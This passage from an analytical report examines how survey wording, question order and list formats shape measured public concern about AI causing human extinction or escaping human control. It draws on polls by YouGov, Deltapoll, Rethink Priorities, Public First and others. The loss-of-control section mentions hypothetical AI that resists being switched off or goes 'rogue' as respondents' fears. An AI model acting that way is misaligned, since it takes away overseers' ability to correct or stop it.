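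In the second poll, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first. Another 10% said it was impossible. YouGov notes that the research company Conjointly asked the same question and got similar results.

Letting people answer that AI cannot possibly end humanity made little difference, which is good evidence that the high figure in the first poll didn't come from forcing people to accept the premise. Most people who chose the new option would probably have told the first poll that they were not concerned. Among those who did not call it impossible, about 51% were concerned (46 ÷ 90).

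The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of question order. YouGov made several changes at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the quotation about profound risks could have lowered concern, while a series of questions about the end of the world could have raised it. YouGov also ran the two versions at different times instead of assigning people to them at random, and the second covered only citizens. The second poll's margin of error, about 3 points, could also have hidden a small change.

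YouGov ran an experiment in its second poll, randomly giving each respondent one of three wordings of its question about the pause. The version with no arguments drew 57% support. The original version, which cited the technology leaders and their fears, drew 61%, and a version that added the critics' case drew 60%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. The results support that conclusion for large effects, but with about 333 people per version, chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points between two of them. The original wording had drawn 69% in the first poll, shortly after the open letter appeared, 8 points more than in the second. The timing, the preceding questions or the slightly different population could have caused this difference.

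### Concern about AI or about everything

The second YouGov poll contains a more troubling result for questions about extinction. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Yet 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general, but at least 23% of respondents (66 − 43) expressed the specific concern but not the general one.

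YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a detailed story more probable than a broader claim that includes it. A specific cause is easier to imagine. Some people may also have become more concerned as the questions went on, since the general question came first. Either way, naming a cause produces concern that people did not report when asked the general question. The Politico question also names AI, so this effect probably raises its figures somewhat.

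One in ten respondents to the YouGov survey were concerned about all nine causes of human extinction it listed, including an alien invasion and a global inability to have children. They account for 10 of the 46 percentage points for AI, or more than a fifth. Altogether, 25% were concerned about aliens ending humanity, and the same share thought this at least somewhat likely. The 46% for AI looks less impressive beside that figure, though it is still much higher.

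Age differences also suggest that these answers reflect a general outlook. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But young adults were also about twice as likely to be concerned about extinction in general (62% versus 29%), and more than twice as likely to expect it within ten years (30% versus 13%). The age gap on AI may therefore have little to do with AI. However, the two age groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, so pessimism alone does not explain the gap.

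The difference between people who used AI and those who didn't is a clearer sign that some people were responding to AI itself. Among those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. A general tendency to worry can't easily explain why the difference was so much larger for AI. Age could explain part of it, since younger people may have been more likely to use AI in 2023.

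The poll also gives some idea of how inaccurate headlines may be when they report perceived risk as fear. While 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were concerned about it, so at least 20% thought it at least somewhat likely but were not concerned. For AI, the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%. A headline that confused them would have been nearly right about the total, but the people who thought extinction likely were not necessarily the ones who were concerned.

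### The expert statement as a survey question

The British government's survey borrowed a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published in May 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside other "societal-scale" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short so that people who disagreed about much else could all sign it.

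That autumn the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned Deltapoll to ask people in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they agreed with the statement. Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 adults online from October 9 to 13, between 1,090 and 1,164 in each country, and weighted each sample to match the adult population. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. The government's summary quotes the statement without the words "from AI". If respondents saw that shorter version, some may have been agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from any cause should be a priority, although the survey was about AI.

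This statement worked well for collecting signatures, but it may be a poor survey item because it combines several claims. To agree, respondents have to accept that AI poses some risk of extinction, that people can reduce it, that doing so should be a global priority, and that it belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who accepts only the first two has no good way to answer. The wording is also difficult, since most people don't use words like "mitigating" and "societal-scale".

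### The large middle group

Many respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. In Germany, 40% agreed and at most 13% disagreed, so at least 47% did neither, making them the largest group. The same calculation gives at least 31% in South Korea, where agreement was highest, so the share must have been at least 31% in every other country too.

The British government describes the result as "broad agreement", which is fair if it means that supporters greatly outnumbered opponents. But it would be wrong to suggest that nearly everyone with an opinion was alarmed. People who neither agreed nor disagreed may never have thought about the subject, or may not have understood the statement. Some may have thought AI dangerous but less so than nuclear war, and others may have wanted governments to deal with AI's everyday harms first.

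Some respondents who didn't agree with the statement were probably worried about related dangers. In nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI. If only 40% of respondents in one of those majority-worried countries agreed with the statement, at least one in ten worried about losing control but didn't agree with the statement.

The middle group probably also includes people who think there is hardly any risk. In the Politico poll, between 22% and 33% called the risk very low or nonexistent, at least about twice the share who disagreed in Deltapoll's survey. Five countries were in both surveys: Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the surveys, but if the warnings of 2026 made people more worried, even more would have dismissed the risk in 2023. More likely, people who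 doubt the risk don't like to oppose reducing it, since agreeing that the world should try to prevent extinction commits them to nothing and disagreeing sounds callous.

### Did people agree out of habit?

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, would also produce low disagreement. The government's published findings allow only a rough check for this, because they include no reversed statement such as "The world has more urgent problems than the risk of extinction from AI".

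Most respondents evidently paid some attention to the content of the statements rather than simply agreeing with everything, since some statements got more support than others. When Deltapoll asked whether independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the United Kingdom and Singapore. Agreement with the extinction statement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, so testing had more support in every country. In Germany the difference was at least 19 points.

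A national habit of agreeing with survey statements also does not explain which countries came first and last. Japan had the least support for expert testing and for a government-backed safety institute, but Germany had the least for the extinction statement. South Korea had the most support for the extinction statement but not for the other two.

This check can't measure how much acquiescence remained. If 10% of people in each country agreed with every statement they saw, all the figures would be up to 10 points too high, but the differences between them would remain. Deltapoll interviewed people online, which probably led to less acquiescence than face-to-face interviews would have.

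Agreement with the statement is also only loosely tied to pessimism about AI. South Koreans were the most likely to agree that extinction risk should be a priority, but South Korea was one of only three countries, with Italy and Singapore, where more people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than the reverse. More Germans saw greater risks than saw greater benefits, yet Germans were the least likely to agree with the statement. Many South Koreans may expect AI to be powerful, which would make both its benefits and the need for precautions seem larger.

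### The effect of naming pandemics and nuclear war

The statement puts AI next to two dangers that people already took seriously. In YouGov's American poll six months earlier, 66% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 53% about a pandemic doing so, both higher than the share concerned about AI. Respondents in October 2023 had also recently lived through COVID-19. Some may have agreed with the statement mainly because they wanted governments to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, and the comparison may have persuaded others that AI is a serious danger too.

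The comparison could equally have lowered agreement. A person who thinks AI carries a small risk of extinction might have supported a statement about reducing it, but objected to ranking it with nuclear war. The two effects could both be large and still mostly cancel out in the total. To measure the comparison's overall effect, a pollster would have to show half the respondents the full statement and the other half a version that ends at "global priority". If more people agreed with the shorter version, the comparison would be reducing support.

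The British survey is most useful as a baseline for October 2023, before the warnings of 2026, but only for later surveys that ask the same question. German results show the problem with comparing answers to different questions. In 2023, 40% of Germans agreed with the expert statement. In September 2026, at least 55% told Public First that they saw a moderate risk or worse. Two months later, *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a release by the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported that just under half feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Plotted on one line, these figures would appear to show alarm rising steeply for three years and then falling within two months, although differences in wording alone could have produced the whole pattern.

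## Asking people to rank AI among other threats

When a survey lets people pick only a limited number of threats from a list, a very small share may pick AI even if everyone takes it seriously.

Suppose that 100 people all put the chance of extinction this century at 10% from nuclear war, 8% from climate change, 6% from a pandemic and 5% from AI. If a pollster asks them for the three likeliest causes, nobody picks AI, even though everyone gives it a 5% chance of causing extinction. If two of them thought AI slightly more likely than a pandemic to cause extinction, 2% would pick AI. And if all 100 lowered their estimates for the other threats to 1% each, 100% would pick AI, even though their estimates for AI hadn't changed.

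### YouGov's list in nine countries

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States about the most likely causes of human extinction. Between 9% and 16% in each country put robots or AI among their top three, compared with 53% to 65% for nuclear war.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 14 to 16 survey of 1,128 adult US citizens from an online panel. Respondents chose from a list of 11 threats, selecting up to three that they thought "the most likely to cause human extinction".

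| Threat (wording shortened) | Share of Americans who picked it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| Pandemic | 26% |
| Asteroid or meteor | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
| Volcano, tsunami or similar disaster | 15% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% |
| Loss of the bees | 11% |
| Solar flare | 7% |
| Zombies | 3% |
| Aliens | 2% |

Another 5% gave some other cause and 10% did not know. The American figure for AI was at the top of the range for the nine countries. On average across the nine, 13% picked AI, one percentage point below the share who picked the bees dying out.

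YouGov asked whether AI was among the most likely causes of extinction, not whether it could cause extinction. YouGov's own researchers, English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026), therefore read too much into the answers when they conclude that people "seem unlikely to consider it an existential threat". In the Politico poll, which covered six countries that were also in YouGov's survey, 55% to 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two surveys were thirteen months apart, with a good deal of alarming news in between, so the question format may not explain the whole gap.

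The three-pick limit also does not fully explain AI's low share, because many Americans did not use all three picks. The shares add up to 208%, or about 208 picks for every 100 people. If the 10 who answered "don't know" picked nothing, the other 90 left 62 of their 270 available picks unused. Each of them made at least one pick and so left at most two unused, which means at least 31 people had a pick to spare. Even if all 16 who chose AI were in that group, at least 15 others could have added AI but did not. Some of them may dismiss the risk, while others may think AI could cause extinction but not that it is one of the "most likely" causes.

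Unused picks also help to explain how nuclear war rose in Britain in 2022 without a matching fall in other threats. In January, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war and 42% picked climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61% picked nuclear war, while climate change was at 41% and the other causes had hardly changed. If everyone had already been using all three picks, nuclear war could have gained 18 points only if the other threats had lost 18 points between them.

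AI has risen on the British list too. Only 5% picked it in 2016, but YouGov (2023) reported a 10-point increase in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction was also in the news. The share reached about 17% in 2023. It had not risen further by August 2025, despite two more years of rapid progress in AI, as no country in the nine-country survey exceeded 16%.

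Americans under 30 were more likely to pick AI (21%) than those aged 65 and over (11%). Competition from other threats can't easily explain this gap, because the younger group also picked nuclear war and climate change more often, which left them less room for AI.

### One pick, or no list at all

A threat is much less likely to be chosen when respondents can pick only one. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 American adults online for the single most likely cause of human extinction and adjusted the results to match the population. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%. AI ranked last among the five threats the question named.

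An estimated 9% of the same respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. So at least 18% (22 − 4) considered extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years but did not name AI as the most likely cause. The same people answered both questions in one sitting, so neither the news nor a difference between samples can explain this gap. This is the best evidence that few people may pick AI from a list of threats even when many believe in the risk.

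Some surveys ask an open question instead of giving respondents a list of threats. From July 31 to August 2, 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, had earlier asked a similar question about extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

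The table compares the formats. The 2023 figures are historical and say little about opinion today.

| Country and date | Format | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2023 | One pick from a short list | 4% | 42% |
| Britain, 2023 | Up to three picks from a list | About 17% | 55% |
| Britain, summer 2024 | Three answers in the respondent's own words | 9% | 42%, including other weapons of mass destruction |
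| Nine Western countries, August 2025 | Up to three picks from a list | 9% to 16% | 53% to 65% |

Nearly everyone in the 2024 British survey gave three answers to its open question, while people choosing from the list in YouGov's British survey picked about two on average. Most threats should therefore score higher in the open format. Climate change did, at 58% compared with 38%, and so did pandemics, but AI's share was lower by almost half.

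Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for why people might choose AI from a list of possible causes of extinction but not name it unprompted. They may not think of AI until they see it on the list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and its presence on a pollster's list makes it seem like a respectable answer. The first explanation seems more likely.

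In the 2023 American poll, Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years. People who hide an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they believed this themselves, so few people seem to have been hiding the belief. But Rethink Priorities warns that the guesses may be inaccurate for other reasons.

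The results of open-ended questions also depend on how researchers sort the answers. In the British survey, an AI model sorted them first and people then checked its work. The 9% included people who wrote "robots" but not those who wrote only "technology". Climate change was the largest single category. But when Rethink Priorities combined weapons of mass destruction with other mentions of war, the total was 75%, ahead of all environmental causes at 65%.

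Political differences suggest that who picks AI depends partly on the other threats on the list. In YouGov's 2025 list, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI, while 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans picked climate change. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when about 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI, and suggested that some Republicans who did not choose climate change chose AI instead. In Britain, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, also tended to mention AI most and were less likely than voters on the left to mention climate change. But in the Politico poll, which did not make people choose between threats, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see a risk from AI.

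These groups are small, and American independents don't fit the explanation well. They picked climate change almost three times as often as Republicans did (33% versus 12%), but the two groups picked AI equally often.

AI's rank among other threats varies less across polls than its percentage does. Asteroids or other cosmic events came ahead of AI in the single-pick poll, in the open question and on YouGov's 2025 American list. They also came ahead in YouGov's American poll of April 2023, where people rated each cause separately instead of picking from the list. People in those years therefore really did rank AI low as a cause of extinction, even though the percentages are a poor measure of how many believed in the risk.

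### Ranking AI among political issues

Lists of political issues measure what people want politicians to deal with first. In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, though 27% thought extinction by AI was likely. The magazine's headline claim that voters who see the danger "don't care" is too strong, because the question allows only two issues and a voter who ranks AI third still cares about it.

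Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The magazine's discussion of the poll cites attitudes to automation as evidence. In most industries, voters opposed banning automation, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. This fits Jain's argument, but it concerns jobs, and people may react differently to a danger that nobody can experience in advance.

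If Jain is right, AI's low rank today does not reliably predict how voters would respond to a serious incident. He compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls taken before the end of *Roe v. Wade* did not show how strongly voters would react to it. British concern about nuclear war jumped in 2022, which is more direct evidence that an event can quickly change how people rank threats.

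When ranking threats, people may also choose a harm they fear AI will cause rather than AI itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem, yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Someone who fears losing a job to AI can reasonably pick "unemployment" from a list of problems, and someone who fears that AI will start a nuclear war might pick "nuclear war" from a list of causes of extinction.

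Everyday worry is another measure of salience. In the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot.

### A test of campaign messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 18 messages to 1,063 people recruited through online panels. The messages covered children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, with three messages on each theme.

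The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent marked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw every message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time. The method prevents people from rating every message highly, and it measures how much more compelling one message is than another as well as their order.

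Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This evidence can help a campaigner choose between these messages, but it does not show that people disbelieve the extinction messages or that those messages have no effect. In the simplest scoring method, a message gains a point each time someone marks it as the most compelling and loses one each time someone marks it as the least. The points always add up to zero, so some theme must score below average even if all 18 messages would persuade everyone to act. To find out whether extinction messages work, researchers would need to compare how many people sign the petition after seeing one with how many sign after seeing none.

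Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One mental-health message, about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled its theme's average from about zero to well below zero. A different set of extinction messages might have done better, but the theme did poorly across so many groups that a complete reversal is unlikely.

Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger protection against extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about it look unpersuasive. However, they favor campaigns about jobs and children, which they hope will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers outside their own experience, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

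The results fit the last of these explanations better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did moderately well. When focus groups discussed dangers to children, participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and the messages about children were among the most effective. The results for the weapons messages also make it harder to claim that people ignore catastrophe, because such weapons could cause one.

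### AI on wider lists of risks

AI ranks much higher when the question is about society in general. For the French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), Ipsos asked 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society. "AI and big data" rose from seventh to second, while climate change stayed first. Reports that AI has overtaken climate change refer to AXA's separate survey of experts. In the previous edition, *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 82% of the experts surveyed worked at AXA.

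The public's ranking is a sign of growing concern, but probably not mainly about extinction. The item combines AI with big data, which brings privacy to mind, and "impact on society" covers everything from unemployment to surveillance. According to AXA's *2024 Future Risks Report*, people who chose this risk that year were mainly concerned about threats to human rights and interests. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of people in 15 countries rank AI development among their top concerns, but that ranking doesn't show which of its effects they fear.

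Changes in the survey may account for part of AI's rise. In 2026, AXA added social fragmentation to the list of risks and increased the number of countries from 18 to 19. In 2025, it had already added four countries and dropped one, and it warned readers to consider this when comparing years. Still, a rise of five places is large for such modest changes.

The Munich Security Conference, which runs a yearly meeting on international security, asks people to rate risks separately instead of picking a few. For its *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), pollsters surveyed 11,099 people online in November 2025 in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Respondents rated 32 risks, including "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", and could give high scores to more than one.

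The index combines answers to five questions about each risk: how great it is for the respondent's country, how soon it is likely to happen, whether it will grow over the next year, how severe the damage would be and how prepared the country is. Analysts convert the average answer to each question to a scale from 0 to 10, add the five scores and double the total, so the highest possible score is 100.

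This formula gives little weight to distant catastrophes, so one can score about the same as a serious but survivable problem that is happening now. Someone who is sure that AI will destroy their country in about 30 years might give it 10 for overall risk, severity and lack of preparation, but expect no change next year, which scores 5. If the eight answers about timing are evenly spaced on the 10-point scale, "in the next 30 years" scores about 2.9, which brings the total to 37.9 and the index score to 76. Someone who thinks cyberattacks are already happening might rate them 8 for overall risk, 6 for severity and 6 for lack of preparation, and expect them to increase a little. With 10 for timing and 7.5 for the expected increase, cyberattacks would have an index score of 75.

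Between 2021 and 2025, AI rose 12 places in the G7 ranking and five in the combined ranking for the other four countries. Even when a survey doesn't limit how many risks people can pick, a risk can rise in the ranking because others fall. Over the same period in the G7, a future pandemic dropped 18 places as COVID-19 receded, and food shortages dropped seven. AI would have overtaken some of these risks even if its own ratings had not changed.

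## Asking about loss of human control

AI could escape human control without killing anyone, so questions about control cover more outcomes than questions about extinction, and many of those outcomes are ordinary. Suppose three people tell a pollster they are worried about "losing control of AI". A shopkeeper is thinking of a chatbot that promised customers an unapproved discount. A retired civil servant is thinking of technology companies too powerful for any government to restrain. A student is thinking of machines that resist every attempt to switch them off. The pollster records the same answer for all three, though only the student is thinking of a catastrophic AI risk.

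### What "control" can refer to

An answer about control is hard to interpret unless the item makes clear who would lose control, of what, and for how long, and few items make all three clear.

The phrase "take over" is a common source of confusion. In 2024, the International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries about AI taking over many jobs now done by humans. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that roughly six in ten were worried. In the 2023 Ipsos poll for the Halifax forum, 60% were concerned that an AI defense system could escape human control and endanger humanity. An editor could headline either result "Six in ten fear an AI takeover", but the 2024 question was about employment, and in that scenario managers would still decide what the machines do.

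People can also lose control of their own lives while other people remain in full control of the AI. In early 2025, Ipsos surveyed people in 16 countries with Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *Click, Trust, Rule*, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) report that 31% of respondents thought AI would reduce "the control people have over their own lives", 31% thought it would increase it and 39% expected no effect. A worker whose hours are set by scheduling software might answer "reduce", even though the software does exactly what the employer wants.

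The table sets these items beside two others that mention control or imply it.

| Survey | Item (wording shortened) | What people would lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government, 2023 | Humans losing control of AI | Command of AI in general, with no time limit or severity given | More than half worried in nearly all of nine countries |
| Ipsos for the Halifax forum, 2023 | AI defense system breaks free and threatens humanity | Command of weapons | 60% concerned |
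| International Social Survey Programme, 2024 | AI takes over many jobs | Work | About six in ten worried |
| Ipsos Predictions, 2025 edition | "Rogue AI" causes significant disruption next year | Command of at least one AI system, perhaps briefly | 35% likely |
| Ipsos, Carleton and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, 2025 | AI changes the control people have over their own lives | Personal freedom of choice | 31% expect less control |

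A pollster can avoid some of this confusion by giving each meaning its own item. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, did so in a study of 16 concerns about AI. One item covered the use of AI for authoritarian control, such as monitoring people and punishing them for their behavior. Others covered superintelligence, the concentration of power among those who control the most advanced systems, and the "ceding of more and more control to AIs", for example over decisions that affect millions of people.

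In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. They rated the remaining concerns as substantially less worrying, and similar to one another. So they were more worried about people using AI to control other people than about humans losing control of AI. This is only one study, but it suggests that answers to a single broad question about "control" could reflect a good deal of fear about governments.

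The item on ceding control also describes a danger that most survey wordings miss. "Losing control" sounds like an accident or a rebellion, but people might also hand over one decision after another because machines make them faster or better, until nobody can take the decisions back. That permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, even if no AI went "rogue". A respondent who fears this gradual outcome could truthfully tell Ipsos that disruption from rogue AI next year is unlikely.

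### The British government's worry question

The survey Deltapoll conducted for the British government in October 2023 has the most direct item on loss of control. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports that in nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about the risk of "humans losing control of AI". It reports the same for the risks that people will use AI to carry out cyberattacks and that AI will help someone design biological weapons.

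Those two adjacent items make the control item easier to interpret. In a cyberattack or a biological attack, a person directs the AI and intends the harm. A respondent who has just considered both is more likely to understand "humans losing control" as a different case, in which nobody is directing the AI. The word "humans" also suggests people in general rather than one careless company. But the phrase doesn't specify that the loss is permanent, so it could also describe a temporary failure of a large system.

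The government's summary groups the three risks together, so it doesn't show which worried people most. All three could have been close to 60% in a given country, or one could have been at 52% and another at 80%. The Ipsos poll for the Halifax forum, conducted at about the same time, suggests that the gap may have been considerable, as 74% were worried about AI hacking tools and 60% about a defense system escaping control. Hacking is more familiar, since many people have received a letter from a company that lost their data, while nobody has experienced an AI system permanently escaping human control.

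Many people worried about losing control of AI even though this has no precedent, perhaps because such worry can include anything from a runaway trading program to the end of civilization.

Older polls suggest that more people worry about losing control of AI than about extinction. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online database of 1,785 survey questions, groups questions with similar meanings and gives the average level of agreement for each group.

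| Group of questions | Questions | Countries | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 10 | 61.6% |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophe | 13 | 10 | 49.2% |
| Perception of an extinction risk | 5 | 2 | 28.2% |

The averages fall in the order we would expect if people worry more readily about a vague danger than a specific one, and worry about things they don't think likely. The sizes of the gaps mean much less, because each average pools questions from about three organizations and several dates, and one strongly worded item could move an average of five or twelve items by several points. The first group also mixes concern about control with concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Someone can fear even a perfectly obedient superintelligence because of who might be giving it orders.

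Trippenbach and colleagues report nearly the same number. They say concern about loss-of-control scenarios has held steady at around 60% in various polls, citing their own 2025 five-country survey as one source. They also say that both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. These claims are compatible, since people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen. The claim that concern has held steady needs more support, though. Unless pollsters repeated the same question, the figure could stay near 60% because milder wording in one country offset a rise in concern in another.

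### Public First's survey of 15 countries

The broadest recent evidence comes from a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, an average of about 1,200 per country. The report on the poll appeared in June 2026, three months before the firm's survey on extinction for Politico. GZERO Media lists the countries as eight advanced economies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Public First did not poll in China (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*).

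Loss of human control over advanced AI systems was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media adds that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. This suggests that Public First asked an open question as well as offering a list. If so, the answers to that question are better evidence of salience than anything in the British survey.

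How spontaneous these answers were depends on what came earlier in the questionnaire. In its 2024 British polling, Public First asked respondents how familiar they were with each risk on a prepared list, from embarrassing fake videos to human extinction, and then how much AI increased each one (Dupont, Ali, Price and colleagues, 2024, *What Does the Public Think About AI? UK, 2024*). If the 2026 respondents saw a similar list before writing their answers, some may have repeated what they had just read.

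Written answers can also be hard to sort into categories. If someone wrote "AI taking over everything and leaving nothing for us to do", a researcher could file it under loss of control or under jobs. "It will know all our secrets and run our lives" could go under control or privacy. A participant in Gallup's test interviews feared that AI would kill people because it would know their weaknesses, and that answer would be just as hard to place. The word "many" is also vague. It could mean 10% of respondents or 40%, and the news coverage of the survey gives no percentage for the fear of AI taking control.

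*People around the world see a winner on AI*, a Politico article (Dahlkamp, 2026), reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job losses topped the list of Americans' concerns. This is consistent with the international summary, because loss of control can be among the most common fears across the 15 countries without being in the top three in the United States. It also fits older evidence from a review of American surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, which found that losing control of AI was less salient than misinformation, automation and loss of privacy.

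Many Americans still see catastrophe as possible despite the lower rank. When the same firm asked about extinction that September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

### Optimistic countries may still fear losing control

Public First asked people whether AI would make society better or worse, and found a wide gap between richer and poorer countries. The balance of answers was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the pessimism in rich countries to fear for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and the optimism elsewhere to hopes of economic growth.

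The survey item is about whether society will be better or worse, so it doesn't show that people in poorer countries are less worried about losing control of AI. Other surveys suggest that they may be more worried. In the 2023 Ipsos poll on AI weapons, Indonesians were the most concerned about losing control and Swedes the least, and Indonesia's figure for rogue AI was also well above average. Some of this could come from a greater readiness to say yes to pollsters. Still, these results are a reason to be cautious about treating optimism about AI as a lack of fear.

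The 16-country survey that Hampson and colleagues describe shows a similar combination of trust in AI and support for regulating it. In its two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, 76% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 31% in North America. But 86% of the African respondents also said their government needed to do more to regulate AI, compared with 80% in North America. People who like and use a technology may still want strong rules for it.

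Not all poorer countries fit the optimistic pattern either. In the International Social Survey Programme's data from 29 countries, respondents in the Philippines were the most concerned about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes. The rest is among people in the same country, so an average for "emerging economies" is weak evidence of what a given Nigerian or Brazilian thinks.

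Among Americans, the mood has worsened quickly. Public First has asked the question about society each year since 2024.

| Americans who think AI will make society | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 39% | 40% | 31% |
| Worse | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| Balance (better minus worse) | +5 | +4 | −9 |

Nearly all the decline came in the last year, and it was steepest among people aged 18 to 24, whose balance went from +4 to −13. Americans remain more hopeful about their own lives than about society. The balance for their personal lives was +5 in 2026, down from +15 two years before. For the next generation it fell from +10 to −4. Fear of losing control could have contributed to these changes, and so could layoffs, deepfakes or the resources AI consumes, which Dahlkamp mentions as a growing American worry.

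### Which country is in control

The Public First survey also asked about control in a political sense: which country makes the AI that everyone else depends on. In 11 of the 15 countries, most people thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. People trusted models from their own country most. Among foreign sources, net trust (the share who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them) was +22 points for Japan and +16 for the United States. China nevertheless ranked tenth, at −8.

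Respondents also cared where companies store their data, and over 75% thought it important that the data stay in the country. This is also a concern about control, and it probably affects how some people interpret the phrase "losing control of AI." A German who worries about that may be thinking of American or Chinese companies. German data centers would address this worry, but not the risk of an AI system that nobody can switch off.

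People also put up with a lack of control that bothers them. Most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Their distrust may still have been sincere, since many may see no good alternative or may need the tools for work.

### What the label "superintelligence" adds

A pollster can describe more and less advanced kinds of AI and see whether opinions change, instead of asking about control. Ipsos did this in the 16-country survey, which interviewed 13,515 internet users from its online panel between February 21 and March 7, 2025, with 500 or 1,000 respondents in each country. Ipsos puts the margin of error at 3.8 points for samples of 1,000 and 5.4 points for samples of 500, somewhat more than the textbook formula gives.

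Respondents said how much they trusted AI overall and three forms of it.

| Form of AI | Description (shortened) | Trust very much | Trust somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI overall | None | 11% | 41% | 52% |
| Narrow intelligence | Does specific tasks as well as people or better, but cannot learn or operate independently | 11% | 40% | 51% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Learns, thinks and performs about as well as people on most tasks | 11% | 36% | 46% |
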